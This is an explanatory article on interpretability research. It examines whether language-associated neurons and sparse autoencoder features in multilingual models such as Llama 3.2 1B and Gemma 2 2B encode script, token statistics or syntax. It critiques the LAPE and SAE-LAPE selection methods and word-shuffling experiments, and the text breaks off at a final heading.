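# Do language-associated features in language models encode token statistics or syntax?

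## What are language-associated features, and what might they encode?

Multilingual language models process many languages with a single set of weights, but some internal components are active mainly on text in one language or a small group of languages. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) calls these components language-associated units. Some are neurons, which belong to the model itself. Others are features, which a second network extracts from the model's internal activity. Researchers can find such units fairly easily, but it is much less clear what the units respond to in a text.

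In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) used text in fifteen languages to search Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, for features specific to a single language. Of about two million features, 540 met their criteria. By counting how often these features were active, they could identify the language of a text almost as well as fastText, a standard language-identification tool. In the earliest layers, the Hindi features were active on postpositions (the counterparts of English prepositions, placed after the noun), parts of auxiliary verbs, and the vowel signs of Devanagari, the Hindi script.

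Suppose that a language-associated feature is active on ने (*ne*), the postposition after the subject in मोहन ने किताब पढ़ी, *Mohan ne kitāb paṛhī*, "Mohan read the book". The feature is active throughout a Hindi newspaper and almost inactive on English or Thai, so it could fairly be called a "Hindi feature". But its activity could depend on the Devanagari letters, the word *ne* itself, the tendency of *ne* to follow names, all the preceding Hindi text, or the grammatical role that *ne* marks. These all occur together in ordinary Hindi text, so observing the feature on such text can't show which of them it depends on.

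### Tokens, neurons and sparse autoencoders

A token is a word or piece of a word that the model processes as one unit. Common English words are usually single tokens, while a word in a language that the model's vocabulary covers poorly takes several. The model represents each token as a vector, which in Llama 3.2 1B is a list of 2,048 numbers, and each of that model's 16 layers updates the vector in two steps. The attention step adds information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward step (or MLP) then processes each token's vector separately. Because attention comes first, the numbers in a feed-forward layer can reflect the sentence so far as well as the current token.

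In the feed-forward step, a matrix and a nonlinear function turn the vector of 2,048 numbers into 8,192 numbers, called neurons, and a second matrix turns these back into 2,048 numbers. A neuron is usually considered active when its value is above zero. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many are active for several unrelated reasons.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get around this. An SAE is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder takes the activation vector x and computes one number, z, for every direction in the dictionary. Its decoder adds the directions up again, each multiplied by its number:

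x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of x, b is a constant vector, d₁ to dₙ are the directions, and the z values are zero or positive. Training brings x̂ closer to x. Each direction is an SAE feature, and the feature is active on a token when its z is above zero.

The SAE must be restricted to a few directions. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the dictionary has many more directions than the vector has dimensions, so without this restriction the SAE could use one direction for each dimension, leave the other directions at zero, and reproduce the vector perfectly while revealing nothing about it.

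SAEs commonly enforce the restriction in one of two ways. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest z values on each token and sets the others to zero. The SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B have 131,072 features per layer and keep 32 of them, or one in 4,096. A JumpReLU SAE, the kind available for Google's Gemma 2 models, learns a threshold for each feature and sets values below it to zero, leaving values above it unchanged. The number of active features therefore varies from token to token under JumpReLU. TopK allows at most K active features, so a feature can drop to zero merely because K others were larger.

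SAEs also lose information, and Qian and Scherrer (2026) point out in *Language Defaults Before Content* that manipulating features cannot reveal what the reconstruction misses. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 4B, they found a signal for English as the default output language. It behaved like a single direction in the model's activations, but no set of sparse features reproduced its effect. So a model can represent something about language that a search through SAE features would miss.

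Much of the evidence on language-associated units comes from comparing two sets of them, for instance the units that researchers select from normal text and the units they select from an altered version. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of items the two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index runs from 0 to 1 and is stricter than the percentage of members two sets share. Two sets of ten units with seven in common contain 13 distinct units, so their index is 7/13, or about 0.54. Two sets of equal size must share about 82% of their members to reach 0.7.

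### Syntactic structure and word order

Syntactic structure consists of the grammatical relations between words in phrases and sentences, such as subject, object and agreement. English relies heavily on word order to signal these relations. "The nurse thanked the driver" and "the driver thanked the nurse" contain the same words, and only their order shows who thanked whom. *Generalized Optimal Linear Orders* (2021) notes that languages with freer word order often put this information into the forms of words instead, but it takes no position on whether the freer order causes the marking or the marking causes the freer order.

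Hindi uses several cues at once. Its usual order is subject, object, verb, but Ranjan and van Schijndel (2024, *Does Dependency Locality Predict Non-canonical Word Order in Hindi?*) found the object ahead of the subject in 233 of the 1,996 newswire sentences they analysed (11.67%). In one of these, "this notice" comes before the director general who issued it. Moving the director general to the front gives another grammatical sentence with the same subject and object, because the case marker *ne* moves with the subject it marks.

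According to *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2024), the subject takes the case marker *ne* if and only if the sentence is transitive and its verb is perfective, roughly the form for a completed action. After a subject with *ne* and an object, a model that has learned this rule should prefer a perfective verb, even when a phrase such as "their carrot" stands in between. Agreement provides another cue, because the verb agrees with the object when the subject carries *ne*. *Linguistic Resources for Bhojpuri, Magahi and Maithili* (2020) illustrates this with the sentence about Mohan, where the verb *paṛhī* has a feminine ending because the object *kitāb*, "book", is feminine, regardless of Mohan's gender.

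Word order, case and agreement are often unnecessary for working out who did what. *Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses* (2022) tested how often people and a language model could do this from the key words alone, and found that they usually could. For example, the words "Mohan", "book" and "read" are enough to tell that Mohan is the reader, because books can't read.

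All this complicates word-shuffling experiments, in which researchers randomly reorder the words of a sentence but keep each word intact. Shuffling destroys word order, but how much other grammatical information it destroys depends on the language. English loses its main grammatical cue, while Russian and Turkish nouns keep their case endings. Hindi is in between. *Ne* is a separate word after most nouns, so shuffling can separate it from its noun and put it next to the verb. After a pronoun, *ne* is part of the word and stays attached, as in *usne kapṛe dhoye* ("he/she washed clothes"), an example from *Hindi-Urdu Adposition and Case Supersenses v1.0* (2021). The feminine ending of *paṛhī* also survives, and *kitāb*, the noun it agrees with, is still somewhere in the sentence.

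### Five hypotheses

A unit might track **script**, in which case it would be active on Devanagari letters whatever the language. Different languages can share a script, as Hindi, Bhojpuri, Magahi and Maithili do, and closely similar languages can use different scripts, as Hindi and Urdu do. A unit that tracked only Devanagari would still look like a Hindi unit in any comparison where Hindi was the only language in that script, as it is among Andrylie and colleagues' fifteen languages.

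A language-associated feature might track the **identity and frequency of tokens**. It would be active on certain tokens wherever they appeared, and its activation rate (the share of a language's tokens on which it is active) would be their combined frequency. Features of roughly this kind seem to be common. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) measured how much of a feature's total activation came from its 30 strongest tokens. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, these tokens accounted for more than half of the total activation in 30% to 78% of features. The features studied were candidates for reasoning features, so the figures may not apply to language-associated features.

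A third possibility is **co-occurrence**, meaning which tokens occur near each other. A unit of this kind might be active when *ne* comes soon after a name, with no grammatical relation involved. The definition of "near" matters, because the pattern could hold between pieces of one word, between neighbouring words, or between words anywhere in the same sentence.

A language-associated feature might also track the **language of the context**, as the model infers it from the text so far. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) found a feature in layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B whose average activation was high on Chinese and low on the other languages they used. That pattern alone fits several hypotheses, but they argued that context plays a role because, in mixed-language sentences, a feature for one language became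 more active on foreign nouns that followed words in that language.

Finally, the unit might track **syntactic structure**. For example, it could be active on perfective verbs whose subject carries *ne*. Many languages lack this construction, including the three other Devanagari languages above, so a unit that tracks it could be language-associated. A unit that tracks subjects in general would not be, since it would be active in every language. However, the token and syntax hypotheses can be hard to tell apart. If *ne* appears exactly when the grammar requires it, a unit that tracks the token and a unit that tracks the construction can be active in exactly the same sentences of normal Hindi.

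More than one of these hypotheses could be true. A unit could need both the token *ne* and a Hindi context, and different units may well fit different hypotheses. A single hypothesis is unlikely to explain all the features that Andrylie and colleagues found. One Hindi feature is active on "Pakistan". Two English features in the last layer differ by style, with one active on conversational fragments and the other on elements of formal writing, such as dates and lists. A Turkish feature is also strongly active on verb endings in Romance languages, and a Japanese feature on pieces of Bulgarian words.

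The descriptions are rough. GPT-4.1 wrote each one from the 40 examples that activated the feature most. When another model call used the descriptions to predict where the features would be active, median accuracy was about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Such labels can also fail outside the languages that shaped them. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested features whose labels described a topic or meaning, and found that they failed to activate on the same meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as in reworded English. Even an accurate label like "postpositions" could describe either a list of tokens or a grammatical category.

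### What the hypotheses predict

Altering text can separate properties that usually occur together, such as token statistics and syntax. Besides shuffling words, researchers have used romanization, which rewrites text from another script in Latin letters, and code-switching, which mixes languages within one text. For code-switching, Deng and colleagues ended a sentence in one language with a noun from another, then compared a feature's activity on that noun with its activity on the noun alone. For a unit associated with Hindi, the hypotheses predict roughly the following:

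| The unit tracks | Hindi words in shuffled order | Hindi in Latin letters | An English noun after Hindi words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Stays active | Becomes inactive | Inactive on the noun |
| Identity and frequency of tokens | Stays active, at the same rate | Becomes inactive, because the tokens are different | Inactive on the noun |
| Which tokens occur near each other | Weakens if the pattern needs neighbouring words; survives if it lies within a word or only needs the same sentence | Becomes inactive, because the tokens are different | Mostly inactive, unless the Hindi words complete the pattern by themselves |
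| Language of the context | Stays active | Stays active if the model recognizes the text as Hindi | Active on the noun |
| Syntactic structure | Weakens where order or a separate marker carries the relation; can survive where word endings carry it | Stays active if the model can still work out the grammar | Active if the noun has the grammatical role in question |

No single column is enough to decide between the explanations. Script, tokens and context all predict that a unit will survive shuffling, so observing that it survives barely helps distinguish them. Romanization does not separate script from tokens, since changing the letters also changes the tokens. Karne also points out that romanized text is largely artificial and models rarely encounter it, so romanizing text changes how natural it is as well as its script. Serbian offers a cleaner test because people write it in both Cyrillic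 and Latin letters. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) relies on software that can convert one into the other without losing anything.

Shuffling also damages both co-occurrence and syntax. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) altered the training text of small English models in two ways that help separate them. In one version, they shuffled the words within each sentence, which keeps the same words together in a sentence but loses their order. In the other, they kept the order but replaced nouns, adjectives, adverbs and some verbs with words of the same grammatical type and similar frequency, which preserves the syntax but breaks up familiar word combinations.

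*The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited* (2025) uses the same two alterations, shuffling and replacement. A reader can still guess the meaning of its shuffled example, "can when cooked eat it's your you supper". In Padovani and colleagues' experiment, shuffling harmed the learning of verb meanings more than replacement did. That result concerns what models learn in training, so it does not show what any particular unit encodes. But replacement would work just as well on test text for trained models. A unit whose response persisted after replacement but not after shuffling would be a much better candidate for encoding syntax than one known only to stop responding after shuffling.

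### The claim to be tested

Verma and colleagues selected language-associated units using normal text, then again using shuffled text, and found mostly the same units. They concluded that the units mainly reflect "token-level and distributional regularities" and depend little on syntactic structure.

The quoted phrase covers both the token hypothesis and the co-occurrence hypothesis, which predict different results in Verma and colleagues' shuffling experiment. Shuffling changes the order of tokens without adding or removing any, so a unit that depends only on which token is present should keep its activation rate and meet the same selection rule again. A unit that depends on two neighbouring words should lose most of its activity, because a random permutation of an n-word sentence keeps a given pair adjacent and in order with probability 1/n. That is one time in twenty for a 20-word sentence,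 which is about the average length in Padovani and colleagues' Wikipedia text.

Shuffling the words in a sentence preserves longer-range co-occurrence patterns that only require two words to appear in the same sentence. A graded shuffle could show which distance matters. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) describes one, in which a single parameter sets how far words move from their original places, from small local swaps to complete disorder. Verma and colleagues used only the full random permutation. If a unit survives that, it may depend on tokens, script or context, and the result counts against a dependence on neighbouring words. Verma and colleagues interpret the losses that did occur, mainly among SAE features for Latin-script languages, as a sign of sensitivity to local distributional patterns, which would make the lost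 units evidence for short-range co-occurrence.

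## How are these features selected, and what does the selection leave out?

Verma and colleagues' conclusion applies to the units they selected, so its scope depends on the selection rules. They selected neurons using language activation probability entropy (LAPE) and SAE features using an adaptation of it, SAE-LAPE. Both methods use activation rates, not where in a sentence a unit is active or what else the sentence contains.

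### LAPE

LAPE dates from 2024, when Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, used it to look for neurons specific to particular languages in Llama 2 and other open models of the time. They ran Wikipedia text in seven languages through Llama 2, with 100 million tokens for each language. For every neuron and every language k, they computed the activation rate pₖ, counting any value above zero as active. They then divided each rate by the sum of the neuron's rates in all the languages, which gives scaled rates p′ₖ that add up to one. The LAPE score is the entropy of these scaled rates:

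LAPE = −Σ p′ₖ ln p′ₖ

The score is zero for a neuron that is active in only one language. It reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of languages, for a neuron that is equally active in all languages.

For example, a neuron might be active on 40% of Hindi tokens and on 2% of tokens in each of four other languages. Dividing each rate by their sum, 0.48, gives scaled rates of about 0.83 for Hindi and 0.04 for each of the others. Hindi contributes about 0.15 to the entropy and each other language about 0.13, for a total of about 0.68. The maximum for five languages is ln 5, or about 1.61, so this neuron is quite selective.

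A neuron that was equally active in Hindi and Thai, and never active in the other three languages, would score ln 2, or about 0.69. This is almost the same score as that of the neuron that clearly favours Hindi. LAPE therefore finds neurons that favour either one language or a small group of languages.

The score also doesn't depend on how often a neuron is active overall. A neuron with rates of 0.004 and 0.0002 would hardly ever be active, but it would get the same 0.68 as one with rates of 0.40 and 0.02. To remove such neurons, Tang and colleagues required a neuron's activation rate to exceed a cut-off in at least one language. They set the cut-off at the 95th percentile of the pooled rates of all neurons in all languages. In the largest Llama 2 model it was 0.515, so the Hindi neuron in the example, with a rate of 0.40, would have been excluded there despite its low entropy.

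Among the neurons that pass, LAPE selects those with the lowest scores, up to 1% of all the neurons in the model. It assigns each one to every language in which its rate exceeds the cut-off. In the largest Llama 2 model, this gave about 23,000 neurons out of 2.29 million. English had only 836, while each of the other six languages had between about 5,000 and 6,200. These counts add up to roughly 34,500, more than the number of neurons selected, because many neurons belong to more than one language.

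The 1% is a quota, so it doesn't guarantee any particular degree of selectivity. Llama 3.2 1B has 131,072 neurons, and LAPE will select about 1,300 of them whether the text is normal, shuffled or romanized, as long as enough neurons pass the cut-off. The cut-off also varies between models. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) reports values of 0.531 for CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B, and describes LAPE as "highly dependent on hyperparameter thresholds".

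### SAE-LAPE

Andrylie and colleagues computed the same entropy for SAE features, but the 95th-percentile cut-off was too low to be useful. It came to 0.0007, which excludes almost no features that are often active. The cut-off was this low because their SAEs keep so few features on each token that the average feature is rarely active.

They replaced the cut-off with two requirements. There must be at least one language in which the feature is active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples. Examples are short texts, averaging about 40 tokens. A third rule assigns the feature to every language where its activation rate is at least half its highest rate in any language. A feature assigned to only one language is language-specific.

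The 98% requirement is strict enough to exclude a feature that is active on 10% of tokens if that activity is concentrated in certain sentences. If the activity were scattered at random, the feature would be absent from about 1.5% of 40-token examples and would just pass.

SAE-LAPE, as Andrylie and colleagues describe it, selects every feature that satisfies the three rules, so the number of features can change with the text. The rules also set no upper limit on entropy. A feature active on 20% of Hindi tokens and 9% of tokens in each of the other fourteen languages would qualify as Hindi-specific, although its entropy would be about 2.68, close to the highest possible value of 2.71. Most of the features Andrylie and colleagues found had low entropy, so the lack of a limit seems to have little practical effect.

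Besides the 540 language-specific features in Llama 3.2 1B, the rules selected 503 that several languages share. The language-specific features and those shared by two to eight languages are mostly in the middle and late layers. Features shared by nine or more languages are mostly in the early and middle layers. Andrylie and colleagues take this as support for the view that a model converts its input into a representation common to many languages, processes it, and returns to a particular language near the end.

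Verma and colleagues kept the 10% and 98% requirements but changed the third rule to count a language only if its rate is at least 80% of the highest rate. This makes it easier for a feature to qualify as specific to one language. If a feature is active on 20% of Hindi tokens and 14% of Bulgarian tokens, Andrylie and colleagues would class it as shared, while Verma and colleagues would class it as Hindi-specific. For the Gemma models, whose SAEs don't limit the number of active features, Verma and colleagues also kept only the 200 strongest features on each token.

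### What the selected features look like

GPT-4.1's descriptions of the 540 features vary widely. A Portuguese feature in the first layer is active on the word *no* ("in the"), and some early Bulgarian features are active on single Cyrillic letters. Korean features in the middle layers respond to honorifics and to verb endings that mark politeness. In the later layers, the descriptions of German features mention verb-final clauses and the words that introduce subordinate clauses, which sounds more like syntax. There are also features for "Thailand" in Thai, "Brazil" in Portuguese, and King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet in Korean.

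Those last descriptions can't be complete. To be selected, the Thai feature must be active in at least 98% of the examples in some language, and far fewer examples mention Thailand. The feature must also be active on many other tokens, presumably more weakly, which the description misses because GPT-4.1 was given only the examples with the strongest activation. Andrylie and colleagues report that when a description implied a feature would be active, it was active 85% of the time on average, but the descriptions covered only 64% of the cases in which the features were active. Similarly, a German feature whose description mentions verb-final clauses is most active in those clauses but may still be active throughout ordinary German text.

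The number of features per language also depends on what text the SAEs were trained on. The research group EleutherAI trained them on a sample of web text in English (74% of documents), German, Spanish, French and Italian. All five languages have fewer language-specific features than the other ten in the study. German has 13, while Russian has 26.

Andrylie and colleagues suggest that English features may be too fine-grained to meet the 10% frequency requirement. An SAE trained on a lot of English can have separate features for many aspects of it, each active on relatively few tokens. The same SAE may have only a few broad features for Russian, which would meet the requirement easily. If so, the selection favours the languages that the SAE represents most crudely.

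### Difference in mean activation

Deng and colleagues used a simpler score. For each feature, they took its average activation over all tokens in one language and subtracted the mean of its averages in the other languages:

ν = (average in the language) − (mean of the averages in the other languages)

They computed this on 100 sentences in each of ten languages, for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked the features in each layer and treated those at the top as language-specific. In most languages, the highest-ranked feature scored far above the rest. They used the top two in their ablations. Their SAEs take as input the residual stream, the running vector that each layer updates, whereas Andrylie and colleagues' SAEs take the output of the feed-forward step.

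The score combines how often a feature is active with how strongly. A feature active on 2% of tokens with a value of 50 has the same average as one active on half of all tokens with a value of 2. Because the score has no frequency requirement, a rare feature can rank highly if it is strong enough, which is impossible under SAE-LAPE. In practice, though, a feature active on most tokens has a large advantage.

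A high score for one language doesn't rule out activity in a second either. Suppose a feature averages 5 in both French and Spanish and zero in the other eight languages. Its French score is still about 4.4 out of a possible 5, because its Spanish activity is averaged over the nine languages other than French. Its Spanish score is the same. Deng and colleagues found such overlap in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, where the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features.

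### What the frequency filters exclude

SAE-LAPE's requirement that a feature be active on more than 10% of tokens in a language alone excludes at least 96% of the features in each layer, whatever they encode. At most 32 features are active on each token, so the activation rates in a layer sum to at most 32, and fewer than 320 features can meet the requirement for a given language. Even if the fifteen languages had no features in common, fewer than 4,800 of the layer's 131,072 features would qualify.

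The 98% requirement matters more for syntax. Suppose a third of Hindi sentences have the *ne* construction. A feature that is active only in those sentences can never be selected, because it is absent from the other two thirds. If it were active on every token of those sentences, it would easily meet the 10% requirement but still fail the 98% one. The same is true of features for questions, relative clauses, passives, conditionals and any other construction that many sentences lack.

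Almost every sentence has a verb, and most have a subject. This is true in every language, so a general feature for subjects would count as shared and fail the rule for language-specific features. A syntactic feature can be selected only if it is active in almost every sentence of one language and much less often in all the others.

Hindi postpositions and Japanese particles could meet both conditions. But grammar is hardest to separate from token identity in these cases, because a few very common words mark the grammatical relation. The selection therefore leaves out most of the features that could have given clear evidence of syntax and keeps those whose evidence is most likely to be ambiguous.

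LAPE, which selects neurons, has no rule about examples, but its cut-off has a similar effect. A neuron must be active on roughly half of all tokens in some language, which excludes most neurons that respond only to one construction, because few constructions cover that much text. A selected neuron could still represent grammar through the strength of its activation. For example, its activation could be positive on most Hindi tokens and much higher on perfective verbs, but LAPE records only whether it is positive.

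The 540 features make up less than 0.03% of the features in the SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B, and they were selected for being frequent and concentrated in one language. Verma and colleagues' shuffling results describe features of that kind and can't be extended to the rest, which may encode syntax or may depend on tokens just as much.

### Selectivity depends on the languages compared

All of these scores depend on which languages are compared. If Bhojpuri, which is also written in Devanagari, were added to the five languages in the worked example, and the Hindi neuron were active on 38% of Bhojpuri tokens, the neuron's entropy would rise from 0.68 to about 1.07, even though the neuron itself had not changed. Under either version of SAE-LAPE, a feature with those rates would be classified as shared by Hindi and Bhojpuri instead of specific to Hindi.

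*Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley et al., 2025) applied LAPE to Llama 3.1 8B with 21 languages, including several closely related ones. Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, about three quarters of each language's total. Dutch and Afrikaans shared 250. If Swedish had been the only Scandinavian language in the comparison, many of those 290 neurons would probably have looked specific to Swedish.

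Languages in non-Latin scripts had more neurons and shared few of them with Latin-script languages. Hindi had 781 and Tibetan 1,492, compared with fewer than 400 for Swedish. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that complex writing systems need dedicated neurons, which may be right, but the entropy score would favour such neurons anyway. A neuron that tracked the Tibetan script would be active in one language, so its entropy would be near zero. A neuron that tracked the Latin alphabet would be about equally active in every language that uses it, so its entropy would be high and it would be much less likely to be selected.

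The same bias affects Andrylie and colleagues' fifteen languages. Eight of them use the Latin alphabet and two use Cyrillic, while Hindi, Thai and Korean each use a script that no other language in the set uses. A feature that is active on Latin letters in general can't be specific to any one of the eight languages. The features selected for Hindi, Thai and Korean may therefore include many that track only script, whereas those selected for French or Italian must depend on something narrower, such as accented letters, particular words or the language of the context. Any difference between the two groups in a shuffling experiment could come from how the features were selected.

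### Comparing whole distributions

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (September 2026) selects neurons for groups of languages as well as for single languages. It uses the full range of a neuron's values in each language, including negative ones, whereas LAPE uses only the share above zero. For every pair of languages, the method measures how much the two distributions of values overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. It then divides the languages into two groups so that they overlap as little as possible. If that overlap is below a threshold, the method selects the neuron and assigns it to the smaller group.

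Using the same seven languages as Tang and colleagues, the method found 403 neurons associated with Chinese in Llama 3.1 8B. Only 27 were specific to Chinese, while the other 376 (93.3%) were associated with groups of languages. Of the 403, 57.6% were associated with only Chinese and Japanese. The share associated with groups was also high in two smaller models, at 88.1% in SmolLM3 3B and 83.4% in Qwen3 4B. Tang and colleagues had already found that about a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons in Llama 2 overlapped, which they thought was probably because the two languages share characters.

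Script could explain much of the new result too. The other five languages (English, French, Spanish, Vietnamese and Indonesian) all use the Latin alphabet, so a neuron that only distinguished Latin letters from other characters would separate them from Chinese and Japanese. The method would assign that neuron to Chinese and Japanese because they are the smaller group, even if it responded to Latin letters. Japanese also has two scripts that Chinese lacks, which fits its lower share of neurons in groups (60.0%). But script can't explain why 915 of Indonesian's 999 neurons are specific to it, since Indonesian shares its alphabet with four of the other languages.

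The method also finds neurons that LAPE cannot select, such as those with negative values in English and positive values in the other six languages. LAPE counts them as inactive in English and about equally active in the other languages, so their entropy is close to ln 6 (1.79), which is too high for selection when the maximum for seven languages is 1.95. In Llama 3.1 8B, LAPE assigned 61 neurons to English, while the new method found 188 English-specific neurons, 70% of which had a negative average on English text.

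For the same model and the same seven languages, LAPE selected 4,587 neurons and the new method selected 2,972 single-language neurons. Only 989 neurons were in both sets, a Jaccard similarity of about 0.15. Part of the gap arises because LAPE's set includes neurons that the new method would assign to groups. Even so, which neurons count as language-specific clearly depends a great deal on the definition.

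Using the full distribution still excludes rarer features. The overlap threshold for Llama 3.1 8B was about 0.40, so at least 60% of the distribution must differ between the two groups of languages. If a neuron behaved unusually only in one Hindi construction that covered a third of all Hindi tokens, its Hindi distribution would still overlap by at least two thirds with its distribution in a language where it otherwise behaved the same way. That overlap is far above the threshold, so the neuron would not be selected.

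## What happens to the selected features when words are shuffled?

LAPE and SAE-LAPE need only activation rates, so researchers can rerun them on altered text and check whether the same units qualify. Verma and colleagues did this on text with shuffled words. Their main experiments used Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, and they repeated the comparison on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

### Texts and procedure

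The texts came from the same three datasets that Andrylie and colleagues had used. XNLI consists of sentence pairs for testing whether one sentence follows from another, PAWS-X consists of possible paraphrases, and FLORES+ has the same sentences in many languages. Verma and colleagues took 1,000 examples per language from each of the first two and 997 from FLORES+, but only some languages had examples from all three:

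| Languages | Datasets | Examples per language |
|---|---|---|
| English, German, French, Spanish | XNLI, PAWS-X, FLORES+ | 2,997 |
| Hindi, Thai, Bulgarian, Russian, Turkish, Vietnamese | XNLI, FLORES+ | 1,997 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | PAWS-X, FLORES+ | 1,997 |
| Other languages | FLORES+ | 997 |

At about 40 tokens per example, this comes to between 40,000 and 120,000 tokens per language, far fewer than the 100 million that Tang and colleagues used.

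Verma and colleagues then randomly shuffled the words within each example. Both versions have the same topics, style and vocabulary, so any difference between the two sets of units must come from word order.

Andrylie and colleagues joined the two sentences of each XNLI pair into one example, such as "Advertisement, replied Tuppence promptly. Tuppence replied right away." If Verma and colleagues kept this format, shuffling could mix words from the two sentences, as in "right Tuppence promptly. replied Advertisement, away. Tuppence replied". Shuffling keeps each word intact, so if the tokenizer splits a word into several pieces, those pieces stay together and in order.

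Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't normally put spaces between words, so it is less obvious what counts as a word. *Local Structure Matters Most in Most Languages* (2022) points out that word-shuffling studies need parsers or good tokenizers to identify words, which limits their use across languages. A program that split text only at spaces would treat most Chinese sentences as a single word and leave them unchanged. The same units would then be selected again because the text was almost the same.

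After shuffling, Verma and colleagues reran both selection methods from scratch with the same settings, recalculating the activation rates in every language. An SAE feature, for instance, was selected only if it met the 10%, 98% and 80% requirements on the shuffled text.

LAPE selects neurons up to a quota, so a neuron whose activation rates stayed the same could still lose its place if shuffling made other neurons more selective.

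The final step compared the two sets using Jaccard similarity. This shows how many units met the selection rule both times, but not whether a unit responded to the same words before and after shuffling.

### How many units qualified twice

In their discussion of the larger models, Verma and colleagues put the overlap under shuffling at about 0.60. For two sets of equal size, the share of the original units that remain is

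share kept = 2J / (1 + J)

where J is the Jaccard similarity. A similarity of 0.60 means that three quarters of the units remain, and 0.70 means that about 82% do. At a similarity of 0.60, for example, about 975 of the roughly 1,300 neurons that LAPE selects in Llama 3.2 1B would qualify again on shuffled text, while about 325 would drop out and 325 others would take their places.

SAE-LAPE has no quota, so it can select different numbers of features from normal and shuffled text. A similarity of 0.60 for SAE features could therefore mean that anywhere from 60% to 100% of the original features qualified again. Suppose normal text yields 20 features and shuffled text yields 12 of those 20. Then 60% of the original features remain. If normal text instead yields the 12 and shuffled text yields all 20, the similarity is still 0.60, but all the original features remain.

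The overlap is high compared with the overlap Verma and colleagues found after romanizing the text, about 0.11 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.25 in Llama 3 8B.

### Differences between languages

The overlap under shuffling was often above 0.7 for Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and the languages written in Cyrillic. Korean, Russian and Bulgarian use spaces, so the lack of spaces in Chinese, Japanese and Thai can't fully explain the high overlap.

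The clearest losses were among SAE features in Llama 3.2 1B, where several Latin-script languages had lower overlap. Neuron overlap was fairly stable across languages. Verma and colleagues suggest that neurons represent language information redundantly, which hides differences that become visible when an SAE separates the activations into features.

They attribute the losses to the features' sensitivity to local distributional patterns in languages that share a script and many word pieces. This is plausible because a feature specific to French can't depend on script alone, as one specific to Thai could. It might instead depend on which word pieces tend to occur next to each other, and shuffling breaks up many of those combinations.

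Verma and colleagues also pooled the units from all languages, keeping those associated with at most three. The pooled sets from before and after shuffling also had a high overlap. Pooling is a more lenient test, because a unit that switched from Spanish to Portuguese after shuffling would count as a loss for Spanish but remain in both pooled sets.

### Activation rates and entropies

Shuffling had even less effect on activation statistics. Verma and colleagues compared the activation rates and entropies of units selected from normal text with those of units selected from shuffled text. The distributions were almost identical for neurons and SAE features in both Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, and the averages for individual languages changed only slightly. They conclude that shuffling affects "*which* features are selected rather than overall activation behavior".

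Some of this similarity comes from the selection method, because both sets of units had to pass the same filters. For example, neither set could contain an SAE feature that was rarely active in every language. A better test is to look only at the units that appear in both sets. Verma and colleagues report that the distributions also remained stable for these units, but they give no figures.

Activation rates can stay stable even though a quarter of the features drop out of the selection, because a small change can push a feature below a cut-off. For example, a feature that is active on 10.2% of Hindi tokens in normal text and 9.8% in shuffled text could drop out although its rate has hardly changed.

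### Larger models

Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B also had consistently high overlap. Verma and colleagues conclude that the reliance on token-level and distributional cues doesn't depend on model size. They tested models with one to nine billion parameters and note that much larger models may behave differently.

Repeating the test on two larger models shows that the result is not limited to one small model. It also makes it less likely that the units survive shuffling only because the smaller models are poor at grammar. However, both larger models come from the same families as the smaller ones. Verma and colleagues also used the same selection rules throughout, so it remains unclear whether another way of choosing units would give the same result.

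### The exception in Gemma's SAEs

The SAE results for Gemma 2 2B are less clear. Verma and colleagues describe the overlap as generally high, but for some languages the selection found so few features that the estimates were unstable. When a set contains only a few features, gaining or losing one or two can greatly change its Jaccard similarity.

The numbers may be small partly because Google trained Gemma's SAEs mainly on English text, so the SAEs may have few features for other languages. But English has few too, and Andrylie and colleagues found fewer language-specific features for English than for any of their other fourteen languages, in both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. This fits their suggestion that English features are often too fine-grained to be selected.

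Verma and colleagues changed the pooled comparison for Gemma's SAEs to include features associated with up to five languages instead of three, which gave them larger sets. A feature shared by French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese would count for Gemma but not for Llama. The larger sets make the estimate more stable but include features less specific to any one language, so the two models' results are not directly comparable.

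With enough features, the overlap was high again. Verma and colleagues therefore attribute the remaining differences to "feature sparsity rather than systematic sensitivity to syntactic structure". This explanation assumes that if languages with small feature sets had more features, those features would behave like the ones in languages with larger sets. That may well be true, but the small sets can't confirm it.

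The small sets also make it hard to tell whether Gemma shares the weakness of Llama's SAEs in Latin-script languages. If a Latin-script language has few features in Gemma, low overlap could come from sensitivity to neighbouring words, the small number of features, or both.

### From the overlap to the conclusion

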